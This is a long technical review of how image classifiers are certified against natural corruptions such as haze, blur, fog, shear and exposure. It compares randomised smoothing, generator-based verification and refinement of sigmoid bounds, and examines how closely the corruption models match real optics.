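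Let the smoothed classifier draw its extra haze uniformly between 0 and 1. If the picture arrives with haze ε, the copies have total haze levels spread uniformly between ε and 1. In the worst case, all the wrong votes on the clear picture came from that part of the range, where they make up a share (1 − p)/(1 − ε). This stays below one half as long as

ε < 2p − 1.

If 90% of the votes on the clear picture are right, the certificate covers all haze up to level 0.8.

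The haze formula treats each pixel separately and keeps its value between 0 and 1, so the law for combining two layers of haze holds for every pixel, including those at the edge of the picture. The result would apply to a network of any size, including a smoothed version of DeepCert's convolutional networks. For haze alone, the enumeration that Pei and colleagues used may still be the better choice, because it gives a certain answer for the original network without a vote. Smoothing becomes more useful when haze occurs together with other corruptions and the list of pictures grows too long to check.

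### Blurs that do not add up

Many realistic blurs don't compose, meaning that applying two blurs of the same type doesn't give another blur of that type. An unfocused lens with a round aperture spreads each point of light evenly over a disc, but applying this blur twice gives a spot that is brightest in the middle. Zoom blur, which averages differently enlarged versions of a picture, and rotational blur, which smears the picture around its centre, don't compose either.

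*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) handles such blurs with a trained substitute, much as Refaeli and colleagues did for the infrared sensor. One part of the substitute network turns the picture into a code, and another turns the blur level into a code of the same size. A third part converts the sum of the two codes into the blurred picture. For each copy, the smoothed classifier draws a random blur level and random noise, and adds the noise to the code. The noise makes up for the difference between two blurs in a row and a single blur.

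If the top label has a share p of the votes and all other labels together have the rest, the certificate covers levels up to Φ⁻¹(p)/M, where

M = max √(1/σ₁² + r²/σ₂²).

Here σ₁ is the spread of the random blur level, σ₂ is the spread of the added noise, and r measures how far the blur is from composing. If r is 0, the limit is σ₁Φ⁻¹(p), as for brightness. With σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.1 and r = 0.2, the limit is about 30% lower than that. More noise would narrow this gap, but it also damages the picture. In one trial with rotational blur on CIFAR-10, raising σ₂ from 0.10 to 0.25 cut certified accuracy from 48.4% to 18.3%.

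These are the main results, with each blur on its own scale:

| Blur | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational | up to 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| Defocus | up to 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Zoom | up to 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but sorts them into 100 classes. The certified accuracy for defocus on CIFAR-10 is low because of the classifier, not the proof, since an attack reduced the actual accuracy to 25.5%, almost exactly the certified value. An ordinary network scored 16.6% under the same attack, so smoothing helped far less than it did against Gaussian blur.

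Hao and colleagues prove that an error in the substitute shortens the certificate proportionally, and they apply this correction to their results. But the certificates, like the infrared proofs, need a guaranteed limit on that error, which samples alone can't provide. M raises a similar concern because it is a maximum, and a search that stops below the true maximum makes the certificate too long.

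### General Lipschitz

TSS needs a separate derivation for each combination of corruptions. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) replaces these derivations with a numerical procedure for any combination that composes. The procedure estimates how fast the vote share could fall, for the worst possible network, as the corruption level moves away from zero. Adding up these falls along a path gives the level at which the share could reach one half, and every level on the path up to that point is certified.

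Korzh and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet, using 500 pictures and only 1,000 copies of each:

| Change | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness within 0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Contrast factor from 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | – | 67% |
| Gaussian blur | 59% | 59% | 0% |
| Contrast and brightness | 62% | 59% | 62% |
| Brightness and shifts of the picture | 46% | 2% | – |

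A difference of one percentage point here is five pictures, so the first four rows show no clear winner, although GSmooth scores zero for blur. That zero is hard to reconcile with the result from Hao and colleagues, who used GSmooth to certify 67.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures for Gaussian blur, slightly more than TSS. Korzh and colleagues also report 0% for GSmooth on CIFAR-10 blur, so the two groups probably used different settings.

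The new method does better on some pairs of corruptions but poorly on larger combinations. For blur, brightness, contrast and shifts together, it certified 20% of ImageNet pictures, with contrast changes of only 5% and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Li and colleagues had certified 32.8% for the same four changes, with contrast changes of 20% and shifts of up to 10 pixels. Korzh and colleagues explain that wide contrast changes combined with shifts damage the copies so much that the correct label often gets less than half the votes, which makes a certificate impossible.

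The procedure also estimates its worst-case curves from samples and fills in the gaps by interpolation. Korzh and colleagues show that the curves hardly change when they use more samples. This is reassuring, but a strict proof would need a bound on the remaining error.

### A certificate for the vote only

All these certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network. Suppose a network mislabels a picture whenever the squared width of the blur is between 5 and 6, and is right everywhere else. With a mean of 10, about 5.8% of the random copies fall in that range, so p is 94.2% and the certificate extends to 21.6. The certificate is valid for the vote, but the network alone still fails at 5.5. Anyone who certifies the vote and then deploys the network alone to save computing time has no guarantee.

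The vote has to run on every picture. At 30 frames per second, 100 copies per frame means running the network 3,000 times a second. Computing a certificate takes many more runs, but it is done only once for each test picture. Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 46 seconds per ImageNet picture for blur and 326 seconds for contrast and brightness together, on one modest graphics processor.

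They need so many copies because nobody knows p exactly. The method counts the correct votes and calculates a lower limit for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. To certify ε = 36 with a mean of 10, p must exceed 98.6%. The classifier can get three votes wrong with 1,000 copies and about 1,250 wrong with 100,000, which is four times as large a share. The confidence applies to each picture separately, so 500 pictures would produce at most half a false certificate on average, which is a minor weakness next to the others.

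The guarantee also applies only to an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. With p = 0.99 and a mean of 10, the correct label might have only 50.6% of the ideal vote on a picture with blur 39. A real vote over 100 copies could then pick the wrong label about four times in ten. The classifier can refuse to answer when a vote is this close, but then it doesn't return the correct label, as the certificate guarantees it will.

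Blur certificates also work in only one direction. If a picture is already blurred, its certificate shows how much more blur would leave the vote unchanged, but not what the vote would have been on the sharp scene. Brightness certificates cover shifts in both directions. If a darkened picture is certified for shifts up to 0.4, and the scene lost only 0.2, the undarkened picture would have received the same label.

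### Windows, edges, rounding and clipping

The additive law is exact for ideal Gaussian blur, whose bell curve extends without limit. Li and colleagues' formula leaves out the finite window, picture edges and rounding that are present when software blurs an image.

A program samples the bell curve at whole pixels, so two narrow blurs applied in turn don't exactly match one blur with their combined squared width. In one dimension, two blurs of squared width 0.25 leave the centre pixel with 64% of its own value, while one blur of squared width 0.5 leaves it with 56%. The difference is negligible for blurs wider than a pixel. About 90% of the random blurs with a mean of 10 are at least that wide, so sampling at whole pixels should rarely matter.

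The program also has to cut off the bell curve at the edge of a finite window. A blur of width 6 needs a window of about 37 pixels to include three standard deviations on each side. The 17-pixel window in DeepCert's public code would cut off so much of the curve that the result would be closer to a box blur, and the additive law would no longer apply. A window that grows with the blur avoids this problem.

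Edges are more troublesome because blurring a pixel near one requires values for the pixels beyond it, which the program has to make up. If it mirrors the picture there, the additive law still holds, because a blurred mirror image is still a mirror image. If it fills the outside with black, the law fails. A real lens instead mixes in light from the scene outside the frame. With a blur of 4 pixels, three quarters of a CIFAR-10 picture lies within two blur widths of an edge, compared with about a fifth of a 224-pixel picture with a blur of 6 pixels. The certificates for small pictures therefore match real lens blur much less closely than those for large ones.

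A camera rounds the blurred picture to whole grey levels before the classifier adds its own blur, so the stored picture is no longer exactly in the corruption set. The practical effect is probably tiny, because each pixel is off by at most half a level and the second blur averages out most of these errors. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues have certificates that also tolerate an arbitrary change with a straight-line length of up to 0.05. Rounding a small colour picture typically moves it by about 0.06, so even that allowance would be slightly too small. Korzh and colleagues mention earlier work by Muravev and Petiushko on contrast and gamma correction that accounts for 8-bit rounding.

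Clipping pixel values at black and white is the biggest problem for these certificates. Li and colleagues leave it out of their brightness and contrast changes, as the runway study did. With clipping, two changes in a row no longer combine into a single change of the same kind. For example, a pixel of 0.9 that brightens by 0.3 stops at 1, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7. The 61.4% for contrast and brightness on ImageNet therefore applies to pictures with unlimited pixel values, not to over-exposed photographs. The ordinary network's score of 0.0% may also be partly due to pictures that no camera can record. Li and colleagues suggest treating the two cut-off points as extra random quantities in the vote, but their published results don't include this.

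## Fog and snow described by a trained image generator

DeepCert's haze formula blends every pixel with the same colour by the same amount. Real fog is patchy and gets thicker with distance, and snow covers some pixels but not others. Nobody has a short formula for such changes that a verifier could use, but a neural network can learn to imitate them from example pictures, and the verifier can then use the trained network instead of a formula.

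### Learning from pairs of pictures

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, worked out how to define a corruption set this way. Their method needs pairs of pictures, each with a clean picture and a corrupted version of it. It trains three networks together, in a design known as a conditional variational autoencoder:

- The encoder receives both pictures and compresses the corruption into a code, which is a short list of numbers.
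- The generator receives the clean picture and the code, and outputs a corrupted picture.
- The prior network receives only the clean picture. For each number in the code, it outputs the average value to expect, μ, and the spread around it, σ.

Training pushes the generator to reproduce the corrupted picture, and pushes the encoder's codes towards those that the prior network predicts. The corruption set of a picture x then consists of every picture

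G(x, μ(x) + σ(x)z) with ‖z‖ ≤ r,

where G is the generator and z measures how far the code is from the average, in units of the spread. Every code within the radius r counts as possible weather.

At r = 0, the generator produces the picture for the average code, which has something like typical fog in it, rather than the clean picture. The radius is therefore not a corruption level in the sense used so far.

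Wong and Kolter trained one generator on 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10 pictures, including weather and blur, and another on photographs of about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting. For CIFAR-10 they set the radius at 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which cover a quarter, half and three quarters of the codes. They then trained a classifier on the worst pictures they could find in the set. At radius 3.9 it withstood attacks on 66.1% of test pictures, compared with 37.2% for a classifier trained directly on the corrupted pictures. Withstanding an attack doesn't prove that every picture in the set is classified correctly, so for certificates they used randomised smoothing, with a vote over random codes.

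### Generator and classifier as one network

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Haoze Wu, Teruhiro Tagomori and colleagues used the same kind of generator for proofs about an ordinary classifier, without a vote. They connect the generator's output to the classifier's input and give the verifier the combined network. The clean picture stays fixed, so μ and σ are constants that can be computed beforehand. Only the code varies, and in their experiments it has eight numbers.

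The generator is a corruption layer with trained weights, like the network that imitates the blur of the wildfire detector's sensor. The blur network approximates an exact function, so engineers could in principle check its error for every input, but they can check a fog generator only against its example pictures.

The combined network is much larger than the classifier alone. Based on the published layer sizes for CIFAR-10, the generators have about 12.6 million parameters and the classifiers only a few thousand. Most of the generator's weights multiply the fixed picture, so their contribution is constant. The verifier must still handle 4,096 ReLUs in the generator's hidden layer and 3,072 output units, one for each colour value.

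### Why sigmoids are a problem

The output units are not ReLUs. Image generators usually end in sigmoid units, which compute

ρ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

The result rises in an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so every pixel value is valid, whereas some of the runway proofs covered pixels brighter than white.

Marabou relies on the two linear pieces of each ReLU, and a sigmoid has no linear pieces. Bound propagation can still enclose the sigmoid between two straight lines, but the verifiers of the time could not tighten that enclosure if the proof failed. In the 2021 verification competition, α,β-CROWN proved 29 of the 35 sigmoid queries for which a standard attack had found no counterexample. It stopped on the other six before the five-minute limit, apparently because it had no other way to continue the proof.

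Wu, Tagomori and colleagues improve the enclosure only where it causes trouble. The method is a loop:

1. Enclose every sigmoid between two lines and ask Marabou for a proof.
2. If Marabou finds a proof, stop. The enclosure contains the true curve, so the proof also holds for the real network.
3. If Marabou returns a counterexample, check whether each sigmoid's output in it lies on the curve. If all of them do, the error is real.
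4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Tighten the enclosure of sigmoids that were off the curve, so that it excludes this counterexample, and ask Marabou again.

Programmers have long used this approach, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, to check ordinary software and hardware. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues add a rule for tightening the enclosure of an S-shaped curve.

### One refinement step

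Take a toy network with one sigmoid, whose input v runs from 0 to 4 and whose output is y. Suppose the correct label's lead over the other label is

y + 0.2|v − 2| − 0.8,

where two ReLUs produce the absolute value. The true lead is lowest at v = 2, where y is 0.881 and the lead is 0.081. The label is therefore always right, but the verifier has to prove it.

The sigmoid is 0.5 at v = 0 and 0.982 at v = 4. The curve bulges upwards between these points, so the straight line joining them lies below it and can serve as the lower edge of the enclosure. At v = 2 the line is at 0.741. The enclosure therefore includes the point v = 2, y = 0.741, where the lead is −0.059, so the verifier reports an error.

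The real sigmoid never outputs 0.741 for an input of 2, so the counterexample is spurious. The refinement replaces the lower line with two lines that meet on the curve at v = 2. The first rises from 0.5 to 0.881 with slope 0.190, and the second from 0.881 to 0.982 with slope 0.051:

| v | Old lower edge | New lower edge | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.621 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
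| 2 | 0.741 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.862 | 0.931 | 0.953 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.982 |

With the new edge, the lowest possible lead is 0.081, and the proof succeeds. The edge is still below the true curve at v = 1 and v = 3, but this property doesn't depend on those values.

For negative inputs the curve bends upward, so the method uses tangents instead of lines between points on the curve. It uses other slopes for ranges where the curve bends both ways, and mirror-image rules for counterexamples above the curve. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues prove that two straight pieces are always enough to exclude a spurious point without cutting off any of the true curve.

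Each new bend works like a ReLU, so it gives Marabou one more pair of cases to consider. The method therefore adds at most 30 bends in the first round and doubles the limit in each later one. The researchers also tried giving every sigmoid edges with two or three pieces from the start. For all six pairs of networks, the average certified radius on MNIST was lower this way (0.098 to 0.137) than with the step-by-step method (0.118 to 0.157).

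### Sheared digits and foggy photographs

The main experiment used shear, which slants a picture sideways, on MNIST digits, and fog on CIFAR-10 photographs. For each of the first 100 test pictures that a classifier got right, the researchers raised the radius in steps of 0.02 until a proof failed or took more than 20 minutes. These are the average certified radii for four of the ten pairs of networks:

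| Corruption and networks | Bound propagation only | Plus splitting of ReLUs | Plus refinement of sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear, smallest pair | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| Shear, largest pair | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| Fog, smallest pair | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| Fog, largest pair | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

Refinement raised the average radius for all ten pairs by about 5% to 13%, a smaller gain than the 25% to 41% that splitting the ReLUs had already given. Proofs at the largest certified radius took one to three minutes on average with refinement, and mostly well under a minute without it.

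The gains were sometimes larger on older problems with pixel-wise bounds and sigmoids inside the classifier. For one nine-layer network, refinement raised the number of certified images from 57 to 96. But when the researchers ran refinement after α,β-CROWN on the 35 competition queries, it settled only one more query.

They also trained a separate generator for each of ten corruptions. These are the numbers certified out of 100 pictures for eight of them:

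| Pictures | Corruption | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Gaussian blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |

Each generator has its own scale, and σ even changes from picture to picture, so a radius of 0.5 may be a large change in fog and a tiny one in blur. The table therefore can't show that fog is much more dangerous than blur. It also doesn't separate pictures with a known error from pictures for which time ran out.

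A last experiment compared ways of training the classifier, using 500 sheared digits and a radius of 0.1. The verifier certified 62.4% of the pictures after ordinary training and 86.6% after training on pictures from the generator, which lowered accuracy on clean digits by less than one percentage point. Test accuracy was a poor guide to what the verifier could prove, since two other methods had similar accuracy on generated pictures (78.7% and 79.5%) but led to certificates for 37.0% and 73.8% of the pictures, respectively.

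### What the radius contains

DeepCert's haze certificates start at the clear picture, but certificates from a learned corruption set are centred on a corrupted one. The shear generator learned from digits with a shear between 0.2 and 1.0, so none of its targets were upright. A certificate with a small radius covers digits with roughly the average shear and may not include slightly slanted ones. For MNIST blur, the training widths ran from 1 to 6 pixels, which also leaves out the mildest blur.

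The certified radii are also small compared with the spread of the codes. If the codes follow the distribution that training aims for, a bell curve of standard deviation 1 for each of the eight numbers, all eight lie between −0.5 and 0.5 in only 0.05% of cases, and between −0.1 and 0.1 in about one case in 600 million. If a generator uses just one of its eight numbers, the shares are 38% and 8%. That could be nearly true of shear, which has a single strength, but patchy fog probably needs several numbers. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues don't report what share of the generator's fog lies within the certified radii, so the 11 fog certificates at radius 0.5 could cover a good part of it or almost none.

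### Faster verifiers and larger generators

The sheared digits became a standard problem when the Marabou team submitted them to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). Verifiers can now solve it quickly. On 18 of the proved queries that Kaulen and colleagues list for 2025, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, PyRAT, each typically took about seven seconds per query. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can now split curved functions as well as ReLUs, so sigmoids are no longer the obstacle they were in 2022.

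The 2026 competition also included much larger generators. One set of problems, from Stony Brook University, has networks with 500,000 to 68 million parameters, some of them vision transformers. The generator takes one number for the distance to a vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings, and produces a picture of the road. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the input distance. In another set, a generator produces runway pictures for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. This generator takes two inputs for the aircraft's position and heading and two for the appearance of the scene.

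These generators generate a whole scene rather than corrupt a given photograph, so the proofs don't certify a classifier against fog. But the proofs do suggest that the size of the generator matters less than the number of free inputs, which is four or five here.

Progress on fog has been slower. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the 2022 authors, repeats the method and results almost unchanged. It also repeats the caveat that the classifiers are smaller than popular designs such as ResNet. Researchers still rely on testing to study how large classifiers handle snow of increasing severity. *CNS-Bench* (2025), for example, measures how much accuracy classifiers lose as snow or a cartoon style gets stronger. Larger ResNets lost less on average.

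### Fog that the generator cannot draw

A proof about a generator's images covers real fog only if the generator can produce images of that fog. The generator may be unable to produce some kinds of fog, and it may also produce images that no real weather could cause.

If the generator produces impossible pictures, the proof is harder because the classifier has to get them right too, but a successful proof is still valid for the realistic pictures in the set. Leaving out some real fog is more dangerous, because the classifier can still fail on the road even though the proof succeeds.

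Wu, Tagomori and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that a mismatch between a formal specification and reality is common in verification and often unavoidable. If a proof fails, the verifier produces a counterexample image, and a person can judge whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. A fault in the generator may point to a gap in its training data. They want people to check both the generator's images and the counterexamples, much as verification teams in industry keep revising specifications with product teams.

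This handles the problem of impossible pictures well, because they turn up as counterexamples. It helps much less with kinds of fog that the generator cannot draw, because no counterexample can show them, and a successful proof produces no picture to inspect.

Wong and Kolter test for fog the generator can't produce by taking a real corrupted picture, searching the allowed codes for the one that reproduces it best, and measuring the remaining difference. On CIFAR-10 the average error was 0.005. If this is a mean squared difference between pixel values from 0 to 1, the typical pixel is off by about 0.07, or 18 grey levels out of 255. That is close enough to look right, but it is more than twice 8/255, one of the pixel-wise bounds in the 2026 competition, and changes within that bound often alter a classifier's answer. Letting every pixel vary by the generator's error would in theory cover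 the difference, but few proofs would still succeed.

A second test measures the error for random codes instead of the best one, to check that the generator is likely to produce something like the real picture. The average error on CIFAR-10 was 0.029. Neither test limits how strange the worst picture in the set can be.

Wong and Kolter also prove a theorem about coverage, which Wu, Tagomori and colleagues cite in support of their approach. Under the theorem, if training has gone well enough, some code within a certain radius closely reproduces the corrupted picture. That radius is larger than √(2D), where D measures how far the encoder's codes stray from the prior network's prediction. For the CIFAR-10 generator, D averaged 69.3, so the radius has to be larger than about 11.8, but the largest radius in the training experiments was 10.2. For the theorem to apply to proofs at a radius of 0.5,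 D would have to be below 1. The theorem gives reason to expect this kind of training to produce good generators, but it doesn't show that the small regions in the proofs contain the fog that matters.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues made their training pictures with an adapted version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption software, so their generator learned to imitate simulated fog. Wong and Kolter's lighting pictures are real photographs, which shows that the method can also learn from real images. Doing the same for fog would require photographing the same scenes in clear and foggy air, keeping some pairs out of the training, and reporting how many of the held-out pairs' codes fall within the certified radius. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues warn that collecting such pictures may be costly, but think the cost may be justified where safety is at stake.

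## How closely the formulas match real haze and blur

A haze formula, like a fog generator, can fail to cover some real haze, but the formula is easier to check. DeepCert's formula is a simplified version of the standard physical law for evenly thick fog in daylight.

### The optical law of haze

Fog droplets scatter away part of an object's light before it reaches the camera. They also scatter daylight into the camera, which adds an even glow, the airlight. Each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light, so the object's light fades exponentially with distance. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this law to add fog to clear street photographs. For an object at distance d, with clear pixel value x and airlight C, it gives

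x′ = e^(−βd) · x + (1 − e^(−βd)) · C.

The extinction coefficient β measures how thick the fog is. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the light still gets through, which is about 3/β. They use the term "fog" when visibility is below 1 km.

DeepCert's haze formula is this law with ε = 1 − e^(−βd) and a single distance for the whole picture. With β = 0.01 per metre, a fog with a visibility of 300 m, the law gives these values:

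| Distance | Scene light that arrives | Matching ε |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 82% | 0.18 |
| 50 m | 61% | 0.39 |
| 100 m | 37% | 0.63 |
| 200 m | 14% | 0.86 |

No single ε describes the haze on a street with a car at 20 m and houses at 200 m. An ε of 0.18 fits the car but leaves the houses far too clear, 0.86 fits the houses but nearly hides the car, and any value in between is wrong for both. ε depends on distance as well as the density of the haze, although Paterson and colleagues call it a proxy for density.

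### A road sign has one distance

Using one distance for the whole image is nearly right for a tightly cropped road sign. The sign is flat and faces the traffic, so its parts differ in distance by centimetres. The formula suits CIFAR-10 less well, because a picture in that dataset may show a truck in front of a distant skyline.

A sign's haze limit fixes the ratio of its distance d from the camera to the visibility V, since ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V). For picture 114 in the DeepCert study, network 1A had a haze limit of 0.451 and 1B had one of 0.225. If the camera stood 20 m from the sign, 1A would label it correctly until the visibility fell to about 100 m, while 1B would fail at about 235 m. These distances are more useful to a road operator than ε, but they assume that pixel values are proportional to light, and that assumption matters a lot for ordinary photo files.

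The crop also contains some background, since a round sign fills at most 79% of a square. In the fog above, a sign at 20 m has a haze level of 0.18, while the trees in the corners may have a level of 0.86. A good classifier ignores the corners, but a proof can't depend on that assumption.

An easy remedy is to mark which pixels belong to the sign and give the background its own haze level, anywhere from the sign's level up to 1. The picture is still linear in the two levels, so the verifier has two free inputs instead of one, and nobody has to measure a distance. A successful proof covers a background at any single distance behind the sign.

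### What a depth map would cost

A whole street scene needs a depth map, which gives a distance dᵢ for every pixel. The corruption set then consists of the pictures

xᵢ′ = e^(−βdᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − e^(−βdᵢ)) · C,

with β running from 0 to some limit. There is still only one free number, but the path through pixel space is now a curve, because the distant parts of the scene fade first. Take the straight line from the clear picture to the picture with β = 0.01. Halfway along it, an object at 20 m keeps 91% of its light and one at 200 m keeps 57%. In real fog that leaves the near object at 91%, the far one keeps only 39%. A certificate for the straight line therefore misses the lighter fogs.

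Approximating the exponential with short straight pieces solves this, as it does for Gaussian blur. If βd changes by h within a piece, the exponential differs from the straight line by at most h²/8. For objects up to 200 m away and β up to 0.01, βd runs from 0 to 2. With sixteen pieces, h is 0.125 and the error is at most 0.002, or half a grey level. The verifier then runs sixteen queries, one per piece, with a small margin on each pixel to cover the error. The sky would need more pieces. α,β-CROWN supports exponentials, so it could also use the exponential law directly.

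Getting the distances right is harder. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) and Mohamed and Huang's *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) both estimate them with a network that predicts depth from a single photograph. On street scenes with laser measurements, Mohamed and Huang's depth estimator had an average relative error of 15%, and about a fifth of its pixels were off by more than 25%. Another method, which starts from sparse laser measurements, had an error of 5%, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which would leave the sky clear in thick fog.

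A 15% error in distance matters most where βd is about 1, where it changes the share of light that arrives by up to 6 percentage points. If the errors differ from pixel to pixel, the verifier has to let each pixel vary separately by up to 0.06, about twice the widest bound in the 2026 competition. In the runway study, noise of 0.05 left more than half of the pictures without an answer. But an error that stretches all distances by the same factor doesn't matter, because it only rescales β.

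For small stored pictures, enumeration may again be the easiest method. As β grows, every pixel value moves steadily towards the airlight and can change at most 255 times. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels therefore has at most 3,072 × 255 = 783,360 foggy versions for a given depth map. At 224 by 224 pixels the limit is about 38 million, and checking that many versions would take about three days per photograph at the speed Pei and colleagues reached with VGG-19.

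### Grey fog and stored pixel values

The encoding in DeepCert's public code uses white haze (C = 1). Real fog in photographs is greyer. Mohamed and Huang estimated the airlight in over 2,000 daytime pictures from two collections and found average brightnesses of 0.64 and 0.86, with red, green and blue nearly equal. Fog at 0.64 darkens the white parts of a sign, which white haze never does.

Covering every grey in that range looks awkward, because the formula multiplies two unknowns, ε and C. Writing w for the product εC removes the problem:

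x′ = x − εx + w, with 0.64ε ≤ w ≤ 0.86ε.

For a fixed clear image, all of this is linear, so Marabou could prove robustness to the whole range of greys in one query with two free parameters.

The tone curve is a more serious problem. The optical law applies to light, but cameras usually store values after applying a curve that reserves more of the 256 levels for dark tones. Under the common sRGB curve, a stored value of 0.5 represents only 21% of full light. If white fog replaces 18% of the light, a black pixel rises to a stored value of 0.46, not 0.18, and a pixel stored as 0.5 rises to 0.63. DeepCert's formula needs ε = 0.46 to match the first and ε = 0.26 to match the second, so no single level fits both, even on a flat sign.

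This changes the visibility figures for picture 114. A black digit reaches the haze level of 0.451 when fog replaces 17% of its light. At a distance of 20 m, that happens when visibility is about 320 m, not 100 m. The mid-greys on the same sign have then reached only level 0.25, so the real foggy picture isn't on the line that Marabou checked.

Engineers could avoid the mismatch by running the classifier on raw sensor data or by building the tone curve into the corruption layer. Enumeration also works, because white haze still produces at most 32,641 different versions of a picture. That limit depends only on each value moving steadily towards white, not on how fast it moves.

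The law assumes a constant airlight, which Sakaridis and colleagues note is generally realistic only in daytime, and its simple exponential needs evenly thick fog. Bad weather also changes several things at once, and a formula with one free number leaves out these combinations. In the Siemens railway study, Otte and colleagues needed six settings for rain alone, and the worst chains of changes did some of their greatest damage on snowy pictures with a windscreen wiper in view.

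### Blur from real lenses

The tone curve also affects blur. In *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*, Lee, Kim and Cho (2026) criticise earlier simulations for blurring the stored values, and apply the blur to light intensities instead. Where black (0) and white (1) mix equally, the stored value should be about 0.74, but blurring the stored values gives 0.5.

The mismatch is worse for bright lamps, because the stored picture clips their brightness at white and no change to the kernel can recover the lost light. For example, a headlight might cover one pixel and be 50 times brighter than the white level. A lens that spreads its light evenly over 50 pixels produces a solid white disc, but blurring the stored picture over the same area gives each pixel only 2% of white.

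The shape of the kernel matters too. An unfocused lens spreads light evenly over a disc. A Gaussian with the same overall spread has a standard deviation of half the disc's radius, but it puts twice as much light at the centre and about 14% of its light outside the disc. A disc of radius 4 pixels completely removes stripes about 6.6 pixels apart and leaves somewhat finer stripes faintly visible with light and dark swapped, while the Gaussian only fades them. The strokes of a digit in a small picture of a speed sign can easily be that close together.

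Real lenses don't produce perfect discs either. In *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) built kernels for lens faults such as astigmatism and coma, which smear a point of light into lopsided shapes. They matched these in size to disc blur and tested 70 ImageNet networks. At the highest severity, astigmatism lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet50 by almost 65 percentage points, compared with 52 for a version with special training. The networks' ranking changed with the kernel's shape, and Müller and colleagues call disc blur a weak proxy for the others. Their strongest kernels are wider than a real camera would normally produce over a whole picture, though the image of a distant pedestrian only tens of pixels tall can be degraded that badly.

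The same lens also blurs differently at the centre and at the edge of the picture. One kernel is still a fair approximation for a cropped sign, as long as it matches the part of the picture where the sign appears. Distance matters less than it does for haze, because a typical car camera blurs everything beyond a few metres by about the same amount. Engineers would therefore need kernels for different parts of the frame but not for different distances. The corruption layer that Brückner and Lomuscio use accepts any kernel, so using measured ones would add no computation for the verifier.

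Modeling blur for close-up scenes and wide apertures requires a depth map. Lee and colleagues simulate 700 lens designs and divide each scene into layers within which the blur differs by less than one pixel. They blur each layer separately and let near objects hide distant ones. An image made this way could be the end point of a straight-line proof, with less blurred versions as intermediate points, as for Gaussian blur.

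### Exposure is not contrast

DeepCert's contrast formula pushes pixel values away from mid-grey, whereas over-exposure multiplies all the light by the same factor and cuts off the result at white. Doubling the exposure raises a stored value of 0.2 to about 0.29 and 0.5 to about 0.69, and turns everything above 0.74 white. The contrast formula would darken the pixel at 0.2 and leave the one at 0.5 unchanged, so no contrast level reproduces an over-exposed photograph.

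A corruption layer for exposure would need the tone curve and the cut-off, but only one free input. Automatic exposure makes the range of that input harder to choose, because the camera sets the factor from the whole scene. Low sun at the edge of the frame can darken a sign in the middle, and a 32-by-32 crop does not show the cause. The range would therefore have to come from recordings with the actual camera. Automatic exposure may also be one reason why fog is grey in photographs, since cameras tend to reduce the exposure for a bright, empty scene.

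### Synthetic and natural corruptions before 2025

An imperfect formula can still be useful if networks that withstand simulated haze also withstand real haze. The early evidence was mixed. Sakaridis and colleagues trained networks on street photographs with added fog, which significantly improved their results on 101 photographs of real fog.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from 204 ImageNet models. They worried that a better network does better on every test, which makes any two tests appear to agree. So they first predicted each network's accuracy on new photographs from its accuracy on the standard test, and counted only the surplus. The surplus on simulated corruptions had a correlation of just 0.24 with the surplus on ImageNetV2, a fresh collection of ordinary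 photographs (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). This result shows that robustness to corruptions doesn't carry over to every kind of change, but it is weak evidence about whether simulated blur predicts real blur, because ImageNetV2 isn't a collection of foggy or blurry pictures.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tested that more directly with 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. These are some of the error rates:

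| Network | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| With AugMix training | 54% | 54.4% |
| With DeepAugment training | 55% | 54.2% |
| With both | 45% | 51.7% |
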